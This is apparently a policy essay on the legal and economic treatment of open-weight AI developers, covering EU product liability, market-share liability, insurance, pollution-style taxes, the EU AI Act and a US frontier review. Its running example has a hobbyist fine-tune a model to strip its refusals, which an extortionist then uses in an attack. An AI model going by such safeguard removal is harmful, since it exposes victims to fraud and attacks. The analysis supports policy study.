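The directive counts software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, but does not count information as one. Its introductory text, which Lexaris reproduces, classes "the mere source code of software" as information and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Weights are not source code, but they are not a complete AI system either, because they need other software to run. A court would probably treat a downloadable model as software, though a developer could dispute this.

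A more important question for open-weight developers is whether they can use the exclusion for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Unbundling AI Openness*, quote the relevant text, which describes software with openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone run, study, change and redistribute it. A university that publishes its code and weights on those terms would probably qualify, but a company that publishes only the weights, under a licence that forbids certain uses, might not.

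It's also unclear whether a company is acting commercially when it gives away a model to attract customers to its cloud service. A company can act commercially without charging a price. The privacy association IAPP (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial activity.

If a business builds non-commercial open software into a product, the business, not the software's author, is liable for defects in the software. Nobel and colleagues consider this a good balance. But the rule depends on a business being in the chain, and the extortionist ran the derivative himself. If the developer's release was non-commercial, the patient may have no manufacturer to sue.

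The hobbyist could count as a manufacturer in his own right. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. Where product safety law has no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

- it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee;
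- it creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Removing refusals increases the risk, but a competent developer will have foreseen it. A hobbyist who gives the derivative away is probably not acting commercially either. (The EU's AI Act has a separate test for when a modifier takes on a developer's duties.)

If the directive does apply to the developer, the patient must prove that the model was defective and that the defect caused her injury. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable use. The developer would argue that the model was safe when published and that the hobbyist created the defect, while the patient would argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards could be removed so easily. If she wins that argument, the extortionist's part in the attack does not reduce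 the developer's liability to her, because a manufacturer stays fully liable when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a case. Once the patient shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, and to present it in an understandable form. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the model was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions. Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and Reed Smith thinks their wording may conflict with the directive.

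A court can presume that a model was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but she would still have to show that the extortionist used a model for which this developer is responsible. The directive covers psychological harm, as the legal blog Inside Privacy notes, along with physical injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so it would not help the fraud ring's victims. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help the clinic either.

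The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have covered claims based on fault, let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases presumed a link between a defendant's fault and a system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later withdrew it. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on each country's rules.

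### When nobody knows whose model it was

If investigators can't identify the base model, the patient may not know which developer to sue. California's Supreme Court addressed a similar problem in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell blamed her cancer on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy. About 200 companies had made DES, and she could not identify which one made her mother's pills. The court let her sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the drug. Each would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it proved that it had not made her mother's pills.

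The rule can charge a company for pills it did not make, but over many similar cases each company pays for roughly the harm its own pills did. That holds only if the products are equally dangerous. If company $i$ has market share $s_i$, and each unit it sells carries a risk $r_i$, its share of the total harm is

$$\frac{s_i r_i}{\sum_j s_j r_j}$$

which equals its market share when every company's $r$ is the same. DES came close to this because the companies used the same formula.

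AI models differ far more. Suppose developer A has 80% of downloads and developer B has 20%. A's downloads are nearly all of small models, while B's are of larger models that are twenty times as likely, per download, to contribute to an attack. A's share of the harm is $0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 \times 20)$, or about 17%, and B's is about 83%. If a court divided the damages in proportion to downloads, A would pay four times as much as B.

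The court would also have trouble measuring the market. The two counts of Hugging Face downloads described earlier disagree widely, and neither shows how much people used the models after downloading them. Some of the largest developers may be outside an American court's jurisdiction. The patient would easily meet one of the *Sindell* conditions, however, since it is not her fault that she can't identify the model.

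A closer parallel is *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), in which relatives of people killed with handguns sued gunmakers for negligent marketing. New York's highest court held that the gunmakers owed them no duty of care in how they marketed and distributed guns. It also refused to divide damages by market share, because guns are not interchangeable and the companies had behaved differently, so a company's sales did not measure the risk it had created. Open-weight models are not interchangeable either, and their developers also behave differently. The decision is binding only in New York, but it makes a claim against these developers based on *Sindell* look less likely to succeed.

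Market-share liability would also give developers a weak incentive to take care. A developer that spent heavily on safety would still pay in proportion to its downloads unless it could prove that its model was not the one used, and a missing watermark would not prove that.

### How much should the developer answer for?

Buytaert (2026), in *Responsibility follows control*, argues that people should answer for the decisions they control. Developers control training, testing and release. Hosts control what they show about a model's origin, product builders decide which actions need human approval, and users are responsible for deliberate misuse. Buytaert draws on his experience as the founder of Drupal, open-source software for building websites. The Drupal project is not to blame when someone builds a fraudulent site with it, but it is responsible for how it handles reports of security flaws.

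By this standard, most of the responsibility for the patient's injury falls on the extortionist and the hobbyist. The comparison with Drupal is less convincing when applied to the developer. Honest site owners want Drupal's security updates, but an extortionist will not swap a model stripped of its safeguards for a safer one. There was also no product builder to limit what the extortionist's model could do.

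Buytaert accepts that releasing a catastrophically dangerous model could be the last chance for anyone to meaningfully control it. He would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the release would make catastrophe much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. By July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open model was that dangerous. He has mass casualties and comparable disasters in mind, so the attack on the clinic would fall far short of his threshold.

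Williams and colleagues want regulators to ask more of developers, who would have to work out which modifications would make a model unacceptably dangerous and add safeguards where feasible. They focus on developers largely for practical reasons, because developers are few and well funded while modifiers number in the thousands. If harm continued, they would later consider duties for some modifiers. A hobbyist who knowingly removed safeguards might then have to register and show that the modified model was acceptably safe.

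Several of their measures, such as monitoring use, checking customers' identities and restricting fine-tuning, depend on controlling access, and they acknowledge that many would be impractical for open models. Developers would mostly have to apply the remaining measures before release, such as altering the model as an attacker might and leaving a safety margin for later improvements. The margin may have to be large. They cite research in which most of the post-training improvements studied raised a model's scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. However, they found surprisingly few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, possibly because the causal link is hard to prove.

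Kapoor and colleagues object that open developers would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to meet duties that make them responsible for downstream use, since they can hardly monitor or prohibit it. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi (2026) sees no reason to treat open developers specially. He compares the case for special treatment to a discredited doctrine that protected charities from being sued, and argues that giving something away for the public good does not excuse carelessness. One might add that open developers can't monitor use because they chose to publish the weights.

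These positions can be reconciled. The objection by Kapoor and colleagues is strong against a duty to monitor every user or guarantee that nobody misuses the model, but weak against a claim that the developer released the model without testing it, which it could have done. Courts can draw that distinction under a negligence rule but not under strict liability.

Nobel and colleagues want open developers to face no heavier liability than closed ones, and want organisations rather than individual contributors to bear it. They worry that open developers are already easier to sue, because their documentation shows plaintiffs where to look for faults. But the same standard of care arguably requires more of open developers before release, because they can't correct their mistakes afterwards.

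Even a negligence rule can discourage the testing it is supposed to encourage. Ramakrishnan warns that developers may avoid investigating and disclosing risks for fear of liability. In the patient's case, a test in which the stripped model wrote working malware would be her best evidence that the developer foresaw the attack. Bloomberg Government advises companies to record their test results because these are a crucial defence in court, which is good advice if the results are reassuring or the developer acts on alarming ones. But a developer that expects bad results, intends to publish anyway, and doubts that anyone will trace the harm back to it has little legal reason to run the test. Ramakrishnan concludes that government bodies or independent experts need the power to check that developers are investigating these risks properly, without waiting for someone to be hurt.

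## When does joining pay for an open-weight developer?

Suppose a regulator runs a scheme in which developers test their models to a set standard before release, and fix or hold back whatever fails. A developer that cares only about money will join if

$$S + B + F + qD \ge C$$

- $S$ is the subsidy it receives for joining.
- $B$ is the private value of joining, such as sales to customers who insist on a tested model.
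- $F$ is the penalty it expects to pay if it stays out.
- $D$ is the expected harm that joining prevents, and $q$ is the share of that harm that someone would otherwise have traced and charged to the developer.
- $C$ is the cost of complying, including the revenue the developer loses while the release waits.

Economists call this a participation constraint. The term $qD$ is the damages the developer avoids by joining. The rest of the prevented harm would have fallen on victims who could not recover their losses, so the developer has no financial reason to count it.

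Suppose joining would cost a developer $6m and prevent $30m of harm, and the subsidy, the private value and the penalty are all zero. (The dollar amounts here and below are invented.) If *q* is 0.5, joining saves the developer $15m in damages, so it joins unaided. But *q* may be closer to 0.05, given how much investigators have to prove about a copied and altered model. Joining would then save the developer only $1.5m, and it would need another $4.5m to break even. It would join unaided only if *q* were at least 0.2.

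A government could pay the developer the $4.5m. This would transfer money from taxpayers to cover part of the $6m, but taxes discourage work and trade, so raising a dollar costs society more than a dollar. If the extra cost is 30 cents per dollar, the subsidy adds $1.35m to the $6m, and the total cost to society is $7.35m to avoid $30m of harm.

The subsidy would be worthwhile even if the estimate of harm were far too high. With the other figures unchanged, society gains as long as joining prevents more than about $7.7m of harm. Without the subsidy, the developer would join only if joining prevented at least $120m of harm.

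A penalty could close the same gap with less public money. Avoiding a one-in-four chance of an $18m fine is worth $4.5m to a developer, and the regulator can impose the fine without tracing any harm. But a developer that can claim an exemption, or release its models from another country, may not expect to pay the fine.

### What the regulator cannot see

In the example, the regulator knew that the developer was exactly $4.5m short. Real regulators don't know what a month's delay costs Moonshot AI, or how much Google would pay to avoid one, and a developer that hopes for a subsidy has reason to exaggerate.

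Suppose three developers are short by $1m, $4.5m and $9m. The regulator can't tell which is which, so it has to offer all three the same amount.

| Offer to each developer | Who joins | Public cost | Cost if the regulator knew each shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1m | The first | $1m | $1m |
| $4.5m | The first two | $9m | $5.5m |
| $9m | All three | $27m | $14.5m |

An offer of $4.5m overpays the first developer by $3.5m and is too low for the third to join. The third may be the riskiest, because testing a more capable model plausibly takes longer and costs its developer more revenue in the meantime.

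Raising the offer to $9m adds $18m to public spending but could still be worthwhile. If the third developer also expects to avoid $1.5m in damages by joining, its compliance cost is $10.5m. Its participation then costs society $15.9m, which is the $10.5m plus 30 cents for each dollar of the extra $18m. That is worth spending if it prevents $30m of harm, though a minister might struggle to justify paying $9m to a developer that needed $1m.

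The harm the scheme prevents also depends on who else joins. If the three models are about equally useful to a fraud ring and the third developer stays out, the ring can switch to the third model. The $9m spent on the first two would then prevent very little harm.

The regulator could reduce the overpayment by refunding testing bills instead of offering a flat sum. But developers would then have less reason to keep the bills down, and the regulator could not tell from the bills how much a delay costs a developer.

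Subsidising the businesses that use models can go wrong in a different way. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses a payment to businesses for each unit of access they buy. Under some conditions, the dominant supplier raises its fee and makes its model less open, and businesses use the model less than they would have without the subsidy. This is a theoretical result about one kind of payment, so it does not show that a grant for safety testing would backfire, but it is a reason to check whether a supplier could capture a subsidy meant for its customers by raising its fees.

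### Developers that can't pay and developers that nobody sues

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, studied people and companies that could cause more harm than they could pay for. Someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because he can't lose more than he has. Shavell found that such people may take too little care and engage in too many risky activities. One of his examples is an electricity company with $100m in assets that builds a nuclear power plant because it would never have to pay most of the billions that an accident might cost.

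In his model, an injurer chooses a level of care that costs $x$. More care lowers $p(x)$, the probability of an accident that would cause a loss of $L$. The best choice for society minimises $x + p(x)L$. An injurer with assets $y$ smaller than $L$, if it cares only about its average outcome, minimises $x + p(x)y$ instead. For a developer that victims may also fail to trace, the expected liability shrinks again, and it minimises

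$$x + q\,p(x)\min(y, L)$$

Suppose a $2m test would cut the chance of a $1bn accident from 1% to 0.5%. The test would prevent $5m of expected harm, so it would be worth its cost to society. The developer will run it if it saves the developer more than $2m in expected damages.

| Developer | Saving under strict liability | Saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full, and victims always trace it | $5m | $10m |
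| Has $250m, and victims always trace it | $1.25m | $2.5m |
| Has $100m, and victims always trace it | $0.5m | $1m |
| Can pay in full, and victims trace it one time in 20 | $0.25m | $0.5m |

Running the test halves the damages the developer expects to pay under strict liability and eliminates them under negligence, provided a court would accept the test as reasonable care. The developer with $250m therefore runs the test under negligence but not under strict liability, which illustrates Shavell's finding that the problem is less severe under negligence.

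If joining counts as reasonable care, the developer saves *q* times all the harm it might otherwise have had to pay for, including harm that joining does not prevent. This saving is small when *q* is low, so a promise of legal protection appeals most to developers that expect to be sued.

Alibaba and Google are probably closest to the last row. They could pay a very large award but may never face one. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish this "disappearing defendant" problem from the judgment-proof problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. A remedy for one problem may do nothing for the other.

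Companies that can't pay for the harm they might cause often don't insure against it voluntarily, because much of the premium would cover losses they would never have to bear. Shavell concluded that a company forced to insure in full would take proper care if its insurer could observe that care and set the premium accordingly, but would take no care at all if the insurer couldn't. Open-weight developers seem like good candidates for compulsory insurance in this respect, because they take most of their care before release and document it in test reports.

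However, insurers pay only the claims that victims can prove. If victims trace the harm to the developer one time in twenty, the test in the example cuts expected claims from $0.5m to $0.25m. The insurer would then cut the premium by about $0.25m, too little to justify a $2m test. Compulsory insurance could therefore help with small developers that can't pay, but would do little about large ones that victims rarely trace. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, also warns that such requirements can shut out parties with few assets, which among open-weight developers would include universities and small laboratories.

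A court could try to offset a low *q* by multiplying the damages. If only one claim in twenty succeeds, an award of twenty times the harm would restore the developer's incentive. But for a $1bn accident the award would be $20bn, and many more developers could not pay it.

Another remedy Shavell considers is to hold liable a third party who has money and can control the injurer, as employers are liable for their employees. Suing a developer over what a penniless hobbyist did with its model is similar, but it reduces risk only to the extent that the developer can control what the hobbyist does, and the developer gave up most of that control when it published the weights.

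Direct safety regulation can work even when the developer has few assets and no one can trace the harm. Shavell notes that it is only as good as the regulator's standards, and that companies that comply still do not pay for the remaining harm. Unless the regulator can also stop a release, a developer could pass every required test and still release a model that does more harm than good.

### Harm with many possible sources

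Suppose a regulator could measure the total harm that open models cause but could not divide it among their developers. Holmstrom's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) analysed a similar problem with joint output. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, set out the standard version. Nobody can observe what each member of a team contributes, so pay can depend only on the team's total output, and the members' shares have to add up to that output.

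If ten members share output equally, a member who works harder does all the extra work but receives only a tenth of what it produces, so each member does too little. Changing the shares does not solve this, because each member would have to receive all of any extra output, and the shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

Dividing damages by market share, as in *Sindell*, is a scheme of this kind with harm in place of output. If joining prevented $30m of harm, a developer with 5% of the market would save $1.5m, the same as with *q* at 0.05, and its rivals would save the other $28.5m without doing anything.

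Research on safeguards has a similar problem. Casper and colleagues describe the science of managing open-weight risks as a collective good, and think private incentives to develop robust safeguards are currently limited. A developer that paid to develop a better method and published it would share the benefit with all its rivals.

Holmstrom's solution is to have an outsider run a scheme in which the payments do not add up to the output. Each member can then gain or lose the full value of any change in it. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied this to pollution whose source nobody can identify. (Karp, an economist at Berkeley, credits Holmstrom's analysis as her starting point.)

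Segerson's main example is a stream that runs past several farms. A regulator can measure the pollution in the water but can't tell how much came from each farm, and the weather changes the reading from day to day. She proposed that each suspected polluter $i$ pay

$$T_i(x) = \begin{cases} t_i(x - \bar{x}) + k_i & \text{if } x > \bar{x} \\ t_i(x - \bar{x}) & \text{if } x \le \bar{x} \end{cases}$$

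where $x$ is the measured pollution from all sources, $\bar{x}$ is the target, $t_i$ is a tax rate and $k_i$ is a fixed penalty for missing the target. When pollution is below the target, the tax becomes a subsidy.

For open-weight developers, a regulator could replace pollution with total harm in dollars, set the tax rate at one dollar per dollar of harm, and drop the fixed penalty. A developer that prevented $30m of harm would then save $30m, no matter how low *q* was, so it would be worth spending $6m to join. But if there were ten developers and the harm exceeded the target by $30m, each would owe $30m, and the regulator would collect $300m. If the harm fell $30m below the target, the government would owe them $300m in total.

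The regulator could avoid paying subsidies by using only the fixed penalty. If joining cut the chance of missing the target from 40% to 30%, a penalty of $60m would make joining worth its $6m cost. But whenever the target was missed, every developer would pay $60m, including those that had done everything the regulator wanted. Segerson preferred a combination, which lets the regulator limit the subsidies and set better terms for polluters that have done more than their share.

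The scheme suits farms better than AI developers. A regulator can measure pollution by sampling a stream, but nobody has a comparable measure of the harm that open models cause. A rise in fraud might come from closed models, or from fraud rings that use no model. The regulator would also need to estimate how much each developer's precautions reduce the total harm. This is *D*, which was hard to estimate in the first place.

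The size of the payments is another difficulty. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmstrom's solution does not generally work when team members dislike risk, and a small developer has good reason to dislike risking a $60m penalty for other people's carelessness. After a $1bn accident, a full tax would charge each developer close to $1bn, so Shavell's problem would return on a larger scale.

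Participation is also a problem. Segerson notes that farmers can't opt out of the tax unless they leave farming. AI developers may be able to opt out and stay in business by publishing from a country that doesn't impose the tax.

The case for taxing total harm is also weaker for AI. Segerson proposed it because monitoring every farm would cost too much. There are few frontier developers, and a regulator can inspect what each of them tested before release. Such inspections seem a better basis for a scheme than dividing the blame for harm that nobody can attribute to a particular developer.

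The tax might still be useful as a threat. Segerson and Wu (2005) analysed voluntary pollution control in which the government would impose such a tax if the polluters did too little. Their results also hold if the threat is to cut subsidies. The design of the tax, and whether the government can apply it retroactively, determine whether the polluters reliably settle on the cheapest way of meeting the target. A credible threat of this kind would raise *F* for every developer at once, though each might still hope that the others would do the work.

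### How an exemption changes the release

Rules can affect how open a developer makes its model as well as whether it complies. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, examined rules that exempt open models from some duties. A developer chooses an openness level $\omega$ between 0 (no release) and 1 (everything public, with no restrictions on use). If it falls short of a threshold $\theta$ set by the regulator, it pays a regulatory cost $p$. A downstream modifier then improves the model. The developer's payoff is

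$$U = \big(\epsilon\omega + \delta(1-\omega)\big)\alpha_1 - \alpha_0\omega - c\,\alpha_1(1-\omega) - p\,[\omega < \theta]$$

Here $\alpha_0$ is the model's base performance and $\alpha_1$ its performance after the modifier's work. The developer earns reputation at a rate $\epsilon$ to the extent that the model is open, and a revenue share $\delta$ to the extent that it is closed. It pays for documenting and releasing the open part and, at a rate $c$, for running the closed part. The last bracket equals 1 if the model misses the threshold and 0 otherwise. The modifier's best response is

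$$\alpha_1 = \alpha_0 + \frac{\omega\big(1 - \delta(1-\omega) - c\,\omega\big)}{2}$$

so it improves a more open model further. Suppose base performance is 1, reputation 0.8, the revenue share 0.5 and the operating cost 0.1, and that the exemption requires more than half openness.

| Openness | Final performance | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost closed | About 1 | About 0.4 − *p* |
| Half open | 1.175 | 0.205 − *p* |
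| Fully open | 1.45 | 0.16 |

Without the regulatory cost *p*, the developer does better with a half-open model than a fully open one. A cost above 0.045 reverses that. But keeping the model almost closed, for a payoff of about 0.4 − *p*, is better than either until the cost exceeds about 0.24. The developer would open the model fully only above that cost. A cost of 0.1 would therefore take 0.1 from the developer without making the model any more open, which Qiu and colleagues call a deadweight loss.

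The developer's best choice also depends on the exemption's openness threshold. If the threshold were only 0.6, the developer could stop there and earn 0.182, more than it would from opening fully. With these numbers, it earns more by opening fully than by stopping at the threshold only if the threshold is above 0.75.

Qiu and colleagues also give a general formula for the cost at which a developer switches from closed to open. Here it gives 0.42 for full openness, using the open model's final performance of 1.45. The formula assumes the same final performance for both choices, although the modifier would improve a closed model much less. Calculating the two payoffs separately gives 0.24. Both calculations hold the revenue share fixed, but in the full model the developer and the modifier bargain over it after the regulator announces the rule.

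Exemptions have less influence on developers of strong models. If base performance were 5 instead of 1, the developer would earn about 2 − *p* from an almost closed model, where *p* is the regulatory cost, and lose 0.64 from a fully open one. If full openness were the only way to qualify, the developer would not choose it at any regulatory cost, and would withdraw the model if the cost exceeded 2. When the model is weak, a rule can help everyone. In one of the paper's examples, base performance is 0.1, and a threshold of 0.6 with a cost of 0.05 raises the developer's payoff from 0.048 to 0.058 and the modifier's from 0.048 to 0.109.

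Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 seem to contradict this, since both are strong models with public weights. Part of the explanation may be that a company that can't charge much for a closed model has less to lose by opening it. Competition may be another part, but Qiu and colleagues model only one developer and leave competition to later work.

More importantly, they assume that openness is generally beneficial and leave out safety risks. Suppose a developer that restricts access to its model must spend $6m on compliance. Opening the model fully would exempt it from that spending but lose it $2m in licence fees, for a net saving of $4m. The exemption would give the developer a reason to choose the kind of release that makes harm hardest to trace, and a subsidy for joining would have to compete with that $4m.

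### Rules that apply only to modifiers

A regulator that struggles to get developers to join might instead regulate the businesses that adapt their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how this can make models less safe.

In the simplest version, a developer brings a model to safety level $\beta_0$ and a modifier then raises it to $\beta_1$. Customers pay more for safer products, and revenue equals $\beta_1$. The developer's cost is $\beta_0^2$ and the modifier's is $(\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If they split the revenue equally, the results are as follows.

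| Minimum safety level | Safety of the developer's model | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Modifier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| 0.49 for the modifier only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the modifier | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the developer and the modifier together bring safety to 0.5. If the law requires the modifier to reach 0.49, the developer can do no safety work and leave it all to the modifier, which accepts this because it still earns slightly more than zero. Final safety is then lower than it would be without the rule, and the developer is better off. Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum just below the unregulated level has this effect however the two divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A minimum of 0.5 or more could not lower safety.

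When the law sets suitable minimums for both the developer and the modifier, each earns more than it would without a rule. A promise alone would not achieve this. Once the developer had invested 0.5, the modifier would do better to stop at 0.75 than to go on to 1, and a developer who expected that would invest less to begin with. A binding rule lets each rely on the other. The resulting gain would count towards *B* in the participation condition, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that it may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

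These results fit honest businesses, such as a company that adapts an AI model for hospitals. Modifiers in the formal model obey the law, earn more by making the product safer and never reduce its safety. A hobbyist who strips out refusals does reduce safety, and a fraud ring would ignore any legal minimum. For them, the safety of the developer's own release matters more than the safety of the finished product. When the law covers only modifiers, the safety of the hospital product falls only from 0.5 to 0.49, but the safety of the published weights, which the fraud ring downloads, falls from 0.25 to zero.

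## How do current laws and programmes treat open-weight developers?

The European Union's AI Act includes versions of the two rules discussed above: an exemption for open releases and a rule for modifiers. The United States has a voluntary federal review that reportedly leaves out open models, several unfinished bills in Congress, and state laws that apply to the largest models.

### The EU's open-source exemption

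Under the AI Act, whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, including by posting its weights for download, is its provider. Since August 2025, the provider of a new model has had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform the businesses that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the first two duties but not the copyright policy or the training data summary.

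To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights, with information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence fails if it allows only research or requires the largest users to negotiate separate terms, as Meta's Llama licence does for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. The developer also can't charge for the model or make people buy support to use it. Posting the model on a site like Hugging Face does not in itself count as making money from it.

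The exemption probably saves developers little. In the formal model by Qiu and colleagues, a developer fully opens its AI model only if doing so avoids a large enough regulatory cost, and some documentation costs little compared with what a strong closed model can earn.

A model with "systemic risk" loses the exemption however open it is. Its provider has all the basic duties, along with the testing, incident-reporting and cybersecurity duties described earlier, and must reduce the risks it finds. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The provider must then notify the Commission, but may argue that its model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

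A common estimate of training compute is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens in its training data. Two well-known open models from 2024 fall on different sides of the EU's line, going by the figures their developers published.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | EU threshold ($10^{25}$) | California's threshold ($10^{26}$) |
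|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | Below | Below |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | Above | Below |

DeepSeek-V3 needed much less compute than Llama because it uses only a small share of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Newer models may well have used more compute than either. Still, a developer that trains efficiently can build a strong model and stay below the threshold, and it then has to test for systemic risk only if the Commission designates the model.

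Under the Commission's guidelines, as a rule of thumb, a modifier also becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original model. For DeepSeek-V3, that would be about $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Someone who fine-tuned the model on ten million tokens to remove its refusals would use about $2.2 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP, which is 500,000 times smaller. The hobbyist in the clinic example would therefore have no duties as a model provider.

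The rule of thumb makes sense if the worry is that a modifier will make a model much more capable, since that usually takes a lot of compute. But making a model less safe takes very little compute, so the Act leaves most of the safety work to the original developer, who has to consider before release what people might do to the model. This at least avoids the problem Laufer and colleagues found with rules that apply only to modifiers, which let the developer leave all the safety work to someone else.

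A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market. Meta's licence for Llama 4 withheld rights to its multimodal models from people and companies based in the EU. Under the guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU but another company builds the model into a product and sells it there, that company becomes the model's provider. Regulators can then deal with that company, but people in the EU can still download copies of the model.

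### The Code of Practice and the Commission's powers

Providers can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that the Code recognises that open models are hard to monitor after release. The Code encourages developers to focus instead on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

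By August 2025, the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI included Mistral, Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and IBM, all of which publish some open weights. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai were not on the Commission's list of signatories. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that they do.

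The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. It must send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply before imposing a fine, so fines are likely to come slowly. Models already on the market before August 2025, including both in the table above, have until August 2027 to comply.

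Some of these powers work better than others against open-weight developers. An order to withdraw a model would remove the developer's upload but not the copies that others have already downloaded, and the Commission may struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe. The Commission can evaluate an open-weight model more easily than a closed one, because it can download the weights without the developer's help.

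Other countries' rules distinguish less between open and closed models. According to Özcan and colleagues, China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both but deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. Britain had no law aimed at advanced open models when they wrote in July 2025.

### The American review and its reported exemption

President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026 that set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before release. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and help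 choose those partners.

The 30-day period was a compromise between a May draft, which allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials, who wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order also rules out using the review as a basis for mandatory licensing, and it lists the "publication" of models among the activities that need no permit.

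The order applies to models based on what they can do and does not distinguish open models from closed ones. The exemption for open models reportedly came two months later, in the framework officials wrote to carry out the order. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, cite three unnamed people familiar with the policy, who said the review would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The White House had not published the framework when they wrote, and Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that it had no plans to.

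Hess says the exemption covers open models made by American companies, while Dahlkamp and colleagues do not mention that limit. If Hess is right, the review could cover a Chinese model like Kimi K3, but its developer, Moonshot, seems unlikely to volunteer an unreleased model to the NSA.

The review also suits open releases poorly because it assumes a period when trusted partners have a model before the public does. This is common for closed models, but there is no such period when a developer uploads its weights for everyone at once. Z.ai created one by releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.

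Despite the exemption, CAISI can test any open model once its weights are public, and it has already tested Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. But the government loses the chance to find a problem while the developer can still fix it or hold the model back.

### The argument over the exemption

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exemption in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). A closed developer controls the model, its safeguards and the computers it runs on, so reviewers can examine what customers will use before it is released. But people soon turn an open model into thousands of variants, so he argues that a government test of the original could be out of date within days and would still give users a "misleading government-approved glow".

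He also argues that fixing this with mandatory testing would push the government towards a licensing system. He says large companies could afford the cost but small American developers could not, and China would benefit. He would prefer open-weight developers to voluntarily publish repeatable evaluations and details of how they trained their models. The government could then test risky deployments as they run, with their tools and permissions, because an AI agent connected to live networks can do things that a file in a repository can't.

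The point about variants is right if the government tests only the released version. But a worst-case evaluation, in which testers alter the model as an attacker would, is designed to deal with that problem. His point about cost is an argument against mandatory testing, and the framework is voluntary. Testing deployments would help with honest businesses, but a fraud ring would not submit its system for testing. The Washington Examiner article ends by saying that capability should trigger scrutiny, which is hard to reconcile with exempting a model because of how its developer releases it.

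MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, takes the opposite view. He traces the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. The campaign opposed suggestions from some officials that the government would restrict Chinese open models. He agrees that banning open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the campaign went too far in winning them an exemption from safety review.

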